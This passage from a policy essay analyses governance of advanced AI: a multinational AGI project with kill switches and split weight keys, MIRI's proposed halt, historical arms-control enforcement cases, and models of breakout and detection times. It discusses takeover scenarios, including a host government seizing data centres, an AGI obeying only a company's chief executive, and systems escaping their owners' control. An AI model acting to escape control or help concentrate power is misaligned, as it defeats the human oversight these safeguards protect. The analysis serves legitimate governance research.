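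Ruritania's neighbours would probably have no say. Half of the equity for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, which gives each about 0.03 per cent if nearly all the world's countries qualify. A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board.

The plan fixes voting shares because, if votes followed population, a country might win control by using AGI to multiply its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change, which is one reason they want the first arrangement to be temporary.

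### If the host seizes the data centres

Votes restrain a government only while it follows the rules. Suppose the project has just built AGI and the American president sends troops into the data centres on American soil. The plan has two protections against this. The leaders of all the founding members have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project also encrypts its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and gives each founder a part. Nobody can decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

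If the switches worked, the United States would lose the half of the project's computing power inside its borders. It could not use its one part of the weights alone, but the other eight founders could decrypt a stored copy without that part and continue the project abroad. The United States might retrain the model from what American engineers knew, but it would need new chips, and partners such as the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply the equipment to make them.

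The outcome is less certain if the model was already running. Chips normally need usable weights to run a model, so troops who reached a working data centre might be able to copy the weights unless tamper-resistant hardware prevented it. MacAskill proposes the split only if it is technically feasible. The host could also disable the kill switches before announcing anything. Its partners might have minutes to decide whether the soldiers were carrying out a coup or protecting the site, and they would be reluctant to destroy American property by mistake.

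MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept these kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only that fraction. This would punish a takeover but leave the United States with its own share.

The fixed term would help least. Members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This could let honest governments correct a bad design with advice from better AI. But a government that had seized AGI would have little reason to respect the deadline. Presidents leave office when their terms end partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying them if they stayed, and AI could make that obedience unnecessary.

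### Safeguards that slow enforcement

In the original example, inspectors found Ruritania's run with about seven weeks left. In that time, members would have to study the evidence and gather two-thirds of the votes. If the AI needed for the operation existed only in encrypted form, six founders would also have to release it. A rule that paused the AI after a worrying safety test could stop the operation halfway.

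Kill switches would not delay a normal operation, but if each founder could use one alone, Ruritania could interrupt an operation by persuading or threatening only one government. If each of the nine founders independently had a 1 per cent chance each year of using its switch by mistake or under pressure, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent.

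Audits, protection for whistleblowers, tests for secret loyalties and a fixed term cause much less delay, because they do not add a vote to each operation. Warnings can also move quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

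Members could save more time by authorising action in advance against any run above the limit. Whoever certified that a run had exceeded the limit would then hold the power to decide, and members would have no vote on whether a particular attack was wise. Votes and split keys protect members by giving them a chance to refuse, but this slows action.

### If a company or a single state gets there first

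If the first AGI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage whoever runs it, a company or a single government might hold such power in the absence of an international body. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could outwit the board or start to ignore it. They also expect the company's government to step in, which would produce a hastily set up state project without foreign partners. A project in which nine governments have votes and kill switches looks safer by comparison.

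A single state would face the same problem of using its advantage without abusing it. Hastings-Woodhouse says that an American project should plan how to use its advantage non-violently, without violating its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She thinks this may prove impossible, and that the project should prioritize diplomacy if it does.

The strength of this reply depends on whether a decisive advantage would arise without a monopoly. Suppose that competing projects have a 30 per cent chance of producing one, and that its holder would have a 20 per cent chance of abusing it. The overall risk is 6 per cent. If a monopoly raises the chance of a decisive advantage to 80 per cent, the monopoly is safer only if the chance of abuse falls below 7.5 per cent. People who expect one project to pull far ahead anyway therefore have good reason to want governments to share it, but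 if several projects would otherwise stay close together, a monopoly could create the danger.

### A verifier's powers, and MIRI's answer

A verifier would hold less power, but it could still be very intrusive. Under MIRI's November agreement, intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through supply records, electricity data and informants. Governments would ban some AI research and monitor the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these people. The ban could later cover other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Article XII would also let member states use force on their own judgement.

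This mandate could also widen, and it has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades. Officials would have a long time to get used to emergency powers and could always claim that the danger remained. Without the research ban, governments might eventually have to monitor consumer computers as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would not be morally desirable.

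In response to the charge of authoritarianism, they concede that governments could misuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training runs and track researchers, but argue that the current course is far more dangerous. A private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. A halt would give people time to create institutions fit to govern superintelligence.

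Scher and colleagues add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting any new powers through shared control by several countries, narrow legal authority and transparency.

Their comparison makes a persuasive case for the agreement over a race with little regulation, but it does not show that the agreement would be safer for liberty than milder national rules or a joint project with strong safeguards. They give no calculation for the figure of one to ten people. Those people would rule only if they could control superintelligence, which MIRI does not expect anyone to manage with current methods. This part of the answer therefore matters mainly to readers who are more optimistic about control than MIRI is. For readers who share MIRI's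 pessimism, the choice is between the risk of government abuse and the risk of extinction.

The best part of MIRI's answer is that the halt would not create a superintelligence for anyone to seize. A government that abused its new powers would still need many soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out its orders, and they could refuse, at least while existing AI could not replace them.

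## Whether states act on an inspector's findings

The case for a verifier assumes that governments will act once inspectors report a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, questioned this assumption in "After Detection—What?", an article published in January 1961. Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and argued mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé thought they were neglecting the harder problem of how to respond to one, because even near-certain detection would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

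### Why detection alone may not deter

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted the consequences of detection into four kinds: world opinion, political reactions, military steps that restore the earlier balance, and steps that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé expected world opinion to achieve little because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to worry a cautious government more than a reckless one, and thought the injured countries might drop them to protect policies they cared about more.

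Restoring the balance would not deter much either. If a country secretly tests a bomb and the others respond by resuming their own tests, the cheat is no worse off than if there had never been a treaty. If nobody notices, it gains a lead. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The others therefore have to make the cheat worse off than before, which means paying for more weapons and accepting the risk of an arms race.

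Better inspectors can't make up for governments that are unwilling to act. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to Ruritania if nobody stops it, and a serious response would leave it 20 worse off than if it had complied. Ruritania can then expect to gain by cheating unless the chance that it is caught and governments respond is above one in three. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, governments must respond to more than 37 per cent of those to deter it. If governments respond to only 20 per cent, even perfect inspectors will not deter Ruritania.

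With AI, rivals would restore the balance by resuming their own training, as Aarne and Petrie expect in a verification-based agreement. If the danger is that developers will lose control of their systems, the rivals' projects would add to the danger from the first one.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq faced the toughest enforcement of any state accused of breaking an arms control treaty. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo within four days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out, the Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991. The resolution kept the embargo in force until Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme under inspection.

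Soon after the Gulf War, inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, found a large uranium enrichment program in Iraq that the IAEA had missed before the war. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. On 18 July 1991, the IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any country. Four weeks later, in Resolution 707, the UN Security Council condemned Iraq and demanded full access.

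Iraq kept hiding what it could, and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. By then the Council's unity was weakening. Roberts writes that some permanent members wanted to buy Iraqi oil again, while American officials implied that sanctions would stay for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, even if inspectors found no banned weapons, which gave him less reason to cooperate. Iraq stopped working with the inspectors in 1998. American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days that December without a new Council vote, and weapons inspectors stayed out for almost four years.

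Later evidence partly reverses Roberts's 2001 judgement that enforcement failed in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991. Inspections backed by an embargo and air power had mostly worked, though ordinary Iraqis suffered terribly under the embargo. Outsiders could not tell that this approach had worked, because a government that has hidden weapons before finds it hard to prove it has none left.

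In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance, and inspectors returned. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain failed to win the Council's support for a resolution authorising force, but they invaded less than two weeks after his report, relying on intelligence that proved wrong. States can therefore launch an unjustified attack despite a verifier's report, as well as fail to act on a report that would justify one.

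### North Korea's thirteen years

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA began in 1992, when inspectors' measurements suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let them visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred it to the Security Council. The IAEA (1993) reported that it could not verify that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, but it did not claim to have found a bomb.

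The Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but according to a United Nations account it decided only "to invite" North Korea to comply. A year later North Korea hurriedly unloaded fuel from its reactor, so inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA suspended most technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency within three days.

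The United States considered bombing the reactor but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. China had said it would not accept sanctions. In October 1994 the United States instead agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors if North Korea froze and eventually dismantled its old ones. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal, later said the pressure of sanctions had helped persuade North Korea's leaders. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze for eight years.

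That arrangement collapsed in 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which no other party had done (International Peace Institute, 2010). The IAEA referred North Korea to the Council again in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern".

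North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed its first Chapter VII sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the inspectors' first finding. States did act during part of the delay, since the American deal held back North Korea's plutonium production for eight of those years. But the Council imposed no penalty when one might still have prevented the bomb.

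Later sanctions on North Korea were much stricter, and a panel of experts investigated who was breaking them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in a 13 to 1 vote, with China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia called the panel biased and said that open-ended sanctions had failed. The United States replied that the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine, although UN sanctions forbid it to export arms.

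Crisis Group points out that Russia had voted to renew the panel in 2022 and 2023, after invading Ukraine. A permanent member that supports an inspector can turn against it when its interests change. The sanctions remained in force, but the Council lost its independent source of evidence about them. Eleven countries, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, then set up their own monitoring team. Russia cannot veto this team but can more easily dismiss it as partisan.

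### Iran after two findings

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Britain, France and Germany tried negotiation first, and the IAEA's Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. In July 2006 the UN Security Council required Iran to stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

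American and European sanctions on oil and banking hurt Iran more than the Council's own measures did. In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members and Germany to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspections. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

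On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board had not yet reported the matter to the Council. It postponed the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and made it only in September 2026.

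The attacks badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants but also ended most inspections. Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten weapons, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but can't check. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, but inspectors have never visited it and do not know exactly where it is, as Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports.

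A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). By October he was urging Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant access at once (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. By mid-November, the Bushehr power station was the only plant that inspectors had recently visited. The IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

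The bombing may have set Iran back further than years of resolutions had, as Israel and the United States can argue, but neither government can confirm this through inspectors. An official finding came one day before an attack, which also gave Iran an argument against the IAEA. Other governments may now wonder whether admitting inspectors would help an enemy choose targets. MIRI's register of chip sites could raise the same fear.

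### How snapback reversed the veto

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual procedure called snapback. The negotiators of the 2015 deal made the return of sanctions automatic unless the Security Council voted to stop it, so that no member could block it with a veto.

The Council wrote the procedure into Resolution 2231. Any participant in the deal could complain that another was seriously failing to keep its promises. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions, or all the old sanctions would come back into force. Passing that resolution required nine votes and no vetoes, so any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could block it.

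Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes on 19 September, so nobody needed to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four. The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the procedure was due to expire.

The restored measures again prohibited Iran from enriching uranium, restricted its trade in arms and missile technology, and froze some assets, though American sanctions already covered much of Iran's economy. The measures did not bring inspectors back. Russia and China said that the European complaint was invalid and that they would not recognise the sanctions. Both could still veto any new measures when the IAEA's Board finally referred Iran to the Council a year later. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility",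 according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Snapback also depends on agreement about who may use it. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, but thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal two years earlier.

An AI treaty could copy the basic idea. For example, a country's chip imports might stop 30 days after an official finding unless members voted to continue them. Ruritania would lose its imports with 19 days of its seven weeks left, but it could finish the run on chips it already had. A shorter period would help, as would a penalty that took away something the run needs every day, such as an operating licence for the chips. Members would have to accept the automatic penalty before anyone knew which of them it would hit. The permanent members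 did not take that risk in 2015, because the snapback they accepted applied only to Iran.

### Syria's reactor and its chemical weapons

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that Israel believed was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the site, let inspectors visit once in 2008 and then refused further access. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. On 9 June its Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council took no action. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the reactor had been gone for almost four years.

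States responded much faster to Syria's chemical weapons, at least at first. Sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August 2013. The United States prepared to attack Syrian forces, and Russia then helped broker a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. On 16 September, UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used, although they had no mandate to say who had used it. Eleven days later the Council unanimously required Syria to destroy the weapons. Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014.

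Syria did not give up all of its chemical weapons. In August 2016, investigators from the UN and the OPCW found Syrian forces responsible for chlorine attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and five weeks later Syrian forces used sarin again. The United States struck a Syrian airbase within three days. In late 2017, after the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

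Russia had thus ended a Council investigation much as it later ended the North Korea panel. But it could not close the OPCW, which exists under its own treaty. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. An AI verifier would be safer if it also had a permanent treaty mandate and funding that did not depend on the Council.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

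The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the closest historical parallel to a violation by the United States or China, because the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and a veto on the UN Security Council. It helped write the convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

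In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter with the Soviet government in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States did not formally complain to the Council. Soon afterwards, it damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts says the failure to prove this charge led many American allies to doubt US evidence in general. A neutral verifier could have helped here, even without the power to enforce.

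The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments raised the programme privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him or endangering other arms control talks. Iklé had predicted this kind of restraint. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. American, British and Russian officials then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped after a few years, and the United States still doubts that Russia complies.

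Another Soviet violation ended better. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, and in 1989 the Soviet government agreed to tear down the radar. A rival with something to offer could therefore persuade a state that the Council could not coerce, but this took six years, and the radar was a building that everyone could see.

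### How long each response took

| Case | Date of finding | First binding Council measure | Months between | What the violator did meanwhile | Who finally acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 18 July 1991 | 15 August 1991, with an embargo already in force | 1 | Hid equipment and documents | The Council, then the United States and Britain | Programme ended in 1991; invasion in 2003 |
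| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | 14 October 2006 | 162 | Froze its reactor for eight years, then tested a bomb | The United States by a deal, then the Council | Still has nuclear weapons |
| Iran, first finding | 24 September 2005 | 31 July 2006 | 10 | Began enriching uranium | The Council, then six powers by a deal | Limits held until the deal broke down |
| Iran, second finding | 12 June 2025 | 28 September 2025, by snapback | 3.5 | Shut out most inspectors after Israel attacked | Israel and the United States by force; three European states by snapback | Plants damaged; uranium unaccounted for |
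| Syria, reactor | 9 June 2011 | None | – | Had already cleared the site | Israel, in 2007 | Reactor destroyed before the finding |
| Syria, sarin | 16 September 2013 | 27 September 2013 | Under 1 | Agreed to join the chemical weapons treaty | The United States by threat, Russia by mediation, the Council | Gave up all its declared weapons, but had not declared everything |
| Syria, chlorine | 24 August 2016 | None; two vetoes | – | Used sarin again | The United States, later with Britain and France | Air strikes, but no Council sanctions |
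| Soviet biological weapons | March 1980 (US accusation; no inspectors) | None | – | Continued the programme | The United States and Britain, privately | Russia admitted it in 1992; doubts remain |

The delays range from eleven days to more than thirteen years, and in three cases the Council never passed a binding measure. Only the responses to Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013 would have come within the seven weeks left in Ruritania's run. In both cases a great power had just used force or was threatening to. Even then, the Council had only passed a resolution, and the violators took months or years to comply.

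The full delays were often longer, because reaching a finding also takes time. Almost four years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the Council's first binding demand. Some violations never lead to a finding. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The small amounts and South Korea's cooperation may explain that decision, but its alliance with the United States may have mattered too.

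The Council acted quickly when its permanent members agreed and everyone could see what had happened, so slow procedure does not fully explain its record. It imposed the embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and ordered every country to cut off terrorists' money 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An inspector's report about missing plutonium made it easier for governments to disagree and wait.

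Individual states acted faster than the Council, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor, and Syria did not rebuild it. The 1994 American deal with North Korea delayed the North's weapons program by eight years. Because of the attacks on Iran, the world lost most of its knowledge of Iran's uranium, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. In every case, the states that acted used their own intelligence rather than relying on the inspectors alone, and they decided whether to act based on their own interests.

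### What carries over to AI

These cases cannot show how often a verifier deters cheating, because they are few and historians know of them through something going badly wrong. A government that considered a secret programme and decided against it may have left no record. Most countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept that promise, and some may have done so because they feared detection.

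Quiet pressure from an ally has also sometimes worked. The United States pressed Taiwan to abandon secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and again in 1988, and Taiwan gave in because it relied on American protection. Such cases rarely reach the Security Council. A state that violated an AI agreement but depended on one ally for chips or defence might give in to that ally, even if the Council did nothing.

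The targets were also weaker than the states that acted against them. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had at most enough plutonium for a few. All of them could still resist or delay, so a stronger violator could probably do so more effectively. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the Soviet example is more relevant to the hardest AI cases than the Iraqi one.

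Nuclear violators usually needed years to build a plant and make enough material, so a response that took ten months could still matter. Ruritania needs only weeks to finish its training run, so if governments spent several months debating a finding, they would act too late. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation and how they would respond.

One such rule could make it a violation of an AI treaty to keep inspectors out of a large data centre for more than a day or two. The 1993 finding against North Korea rested largely on its refusal to open two sites, so the IAEA did not have to prove what was inside them. Under a similar rule, Ruritania could no longer use the lack of proof as a defence. But a government with real military secrets in the building would have as much reason to refuse as one with a forbidden training run.

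AI inspectors might also lack the kind of public event that made the Council act. North Korea's nuclear test shook the ground, and the Council responded within a week. Finishing a training run produces no comparable signal, so the first public sign that a system exists might be an attack or an accident.

### If governments thought their own survival was at stake

Supporters of a treaty can reply that most of these violations threatened only some countries. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states cared little about North Korea's weapons, and East Asian states little about Iraq's. If governments believed that a superintelligence built in Ruritania would kill everyone, they would have no reason to leave the problem to Ruritania's neighbours. Russia and China would gain nothing by protecting Ruritania with a veto.

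Two past cases give some support to this. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. American ships began to enforce a blockade eight days later, and the Soviet government agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, so seven weeks would have been more than enough. Israel, which regards hostile neighbours' nuclear programmes as a threat to its existence, also acted quickly against Syria.

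However, the Syrian case also shows that close allies with similar evidence can make different decisions, depending on how much danger they believe they face. In 2007 Israel shared its evidence with the United States and asked it to bomb the reactor. President George W. Bush refused, because American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel, which felt more threatened, attacked. Governments that disagree about the danger from AI would probably also respond differently to the same findings.

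If everyone were convinced that the run could kill them, Ruritania's leaders would have no reason to start it. A deliberate violation is therefore most likely when somebody doubts the danger, and the violator's allies may share those doubts. Fear would help enforcement most if only a few reckless people were unconvinced, and much less if half the world's governments thought the treaty was a way to keep them behind.

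Fear can also make governments act on weak evidence, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq after the attacks of 2001. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 large data centres and one of them contains a forbidden run. If their first test catches 95 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites, they can expect about ten false alarms for every real one. A government that bombed a site after the first alarm would be right less than 9 per cent of the time. Further checks would improve those odds but would use up some of the seven weeks.

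## Whether superior AI could stop a rival, in time and under control

An exclusive developer might not have to wait for the Security Council, because its own AI could disable a forbidden project within hours of a violation being found. But somebody would still have to find the project before it finished. The AI would also have to be able to break into a guarded site, and it would have to stop where its owners told it to.

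### Finding, deciding and acting before the run ends

Enforcement against a secret project succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time.

The delays in past cases suggest how large the left-hand side might be. Suppose detection takes five weeks, as it did with Ruritania, and action takes one week after the decision. If the Security Council decides as quickly as it did over sarin in Syria (11 days), the total is 53 days. It is 150 days if the decision takes as long as the return of sanctions on Iran in 2025, and 352 days if it takes as long as the first binding demand on Iran in 2006. If members have instead authorised the developer in advance and its AI needs one day to act, the total falls to 36 days.

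Estimates of AI breakout times vary even more. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer copy new ideas from a leader that has stopped. But because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower restarts after a year and 5.7 months if it restarts after two, even though the visible gap has not changed.

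Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives much shorter times. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China that holds back AI software while computing power keeps growing. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as at the start of the deal, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year at the start would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

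| Breakout time | Council as fast as over Syria (53 days) | As over Iran in 2025 (150 days) | As over Iran in 2005–06 (352 days) | AI authorised in advance (36 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks or less | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 87 days (Ruritania) | In time | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 5.7 months | In time | In time | Too late | In time |
| 12 months | In time | In time | In time, by 13 days | In time |
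| 10 years (if states had destroyed the world's AI chips) | In time | In time | In time | In time |

Superior AI makes the most difference when the breakout takes a few months and governments are slow. It makes no difference when the breakout takes two weeks, because detection takes 35 of the 36 days it needs to stop a rival. Inspectors who watched every large site continuously might cut those 35 days to one or two, but a verifier could do that too. Hidden sites are harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clandestine nuclear programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, some of which had been running for years.

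Most of the time saved comes from the advance authorisation, not the AI, and members could give the same authority to an air force. Advance authorisation also removes the time to check whether an alarm is false.

An uncertain response can still deter a government that weighs its chances. In Gan's example, a roughly 32 per cent chance that the rival finds out in time is enough, close to the one in three that deterred Ruritania earlier. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That might be tolerable in an ordinary rivalry, but not if a single breakout could kill everyone.

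Inspectors also have to work harder as the time to respond shrinks. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and control, so the dates are illustrations. The shrinking response time depends less on those values because it results from letting chips accumulate during a pause.

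### How long a lead protects

A developer with far more computing power than anyone else can still lose its protection if better algorithms let others do more with less. Suppose that it takes all the developer's chips to train a dangerous system today, and that a rival has 1/*R* as much computing power. If better algorithms divide the computing needed by *g* every year, the rival needs 1/*gᵗ* of today's amount after *t* years. It can train the same system once *gᵗ* = *R*, which happens after

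*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

| Rival's share of the developer's computing power | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

A hidden project could plausibly have one hundredth as many chips as the developer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the developer had a million such chips, a rival just under the 10-megawatt threshold would have about a hundredth as many. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no known owner, so the rival would have enough places to get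 them. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more hopeful forecast for inspections, in which the United States is confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are in sites it can audit. That would leave up to 1.5 per cent, or about one sixty-seventh of China's total, outside those sites.

Researchers' estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that puts it between 2 and 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3 to 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 or 60 from the same models, depending on how it averages them, and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

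The lower figures mostly come from older AI systems and cover only the main phase of training. The higher figures include the refinement after that phase, which has improved quickly since 2023. They also rest on few data points and on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high for similar reasons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its own figures would give a *g* of 5¹², or about 244 million.

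The formula also assumes that a small rival benefits from better algorithms as much as a large developer does, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain came from two innovations that save more computing at larger scale. As Epoch AI describes the paper's experiments, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. A rival that stayed small would miss some of that gain and take longer than the table suggests.

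Other simplifications make the rival look too slow. At *g* = 3, a rival that doubled its stock of chips every year would need 2.6 years instead of 4.2. It could also train its system on a better system's answers, which can save a lot of computing. An exclusive developer that sold access to its AI would be supplying those answers.

States also have some control over *g*. If a ban on research cut it to 1.2, a rival with a hundredth of the computing power would need 25 years. The developer's lead would then last mainly because of the treaty.

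### Why staying ahead is not enough

The developer will also have improved by the time the rival trains its system, and after 4.2 years its lead might be as large as ever. Supporters of Plan A find this reassuring. Rodriguez and Cox, for example, report the claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

A lead of several years makes it less likely that the rival will dominate everyone else. But a system that can design a pathogen or escape its owner's control is dangerous however far it trails the best one. Against these dangers, the lead helps only if the developer has used those years to build and spread defences, or stops the rival first.

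Stopping the rival may be impossible once it has trained its model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. The best freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments need to prevent the training.

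Theft would end the developer's lead faster than better algorithms would, because a rival that stole the model would have it the same day, however few chips it owned. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who advise the US government on AI security, judge in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. An exclusive developer would hire from those laboratories and be a more valuable target than any of them.

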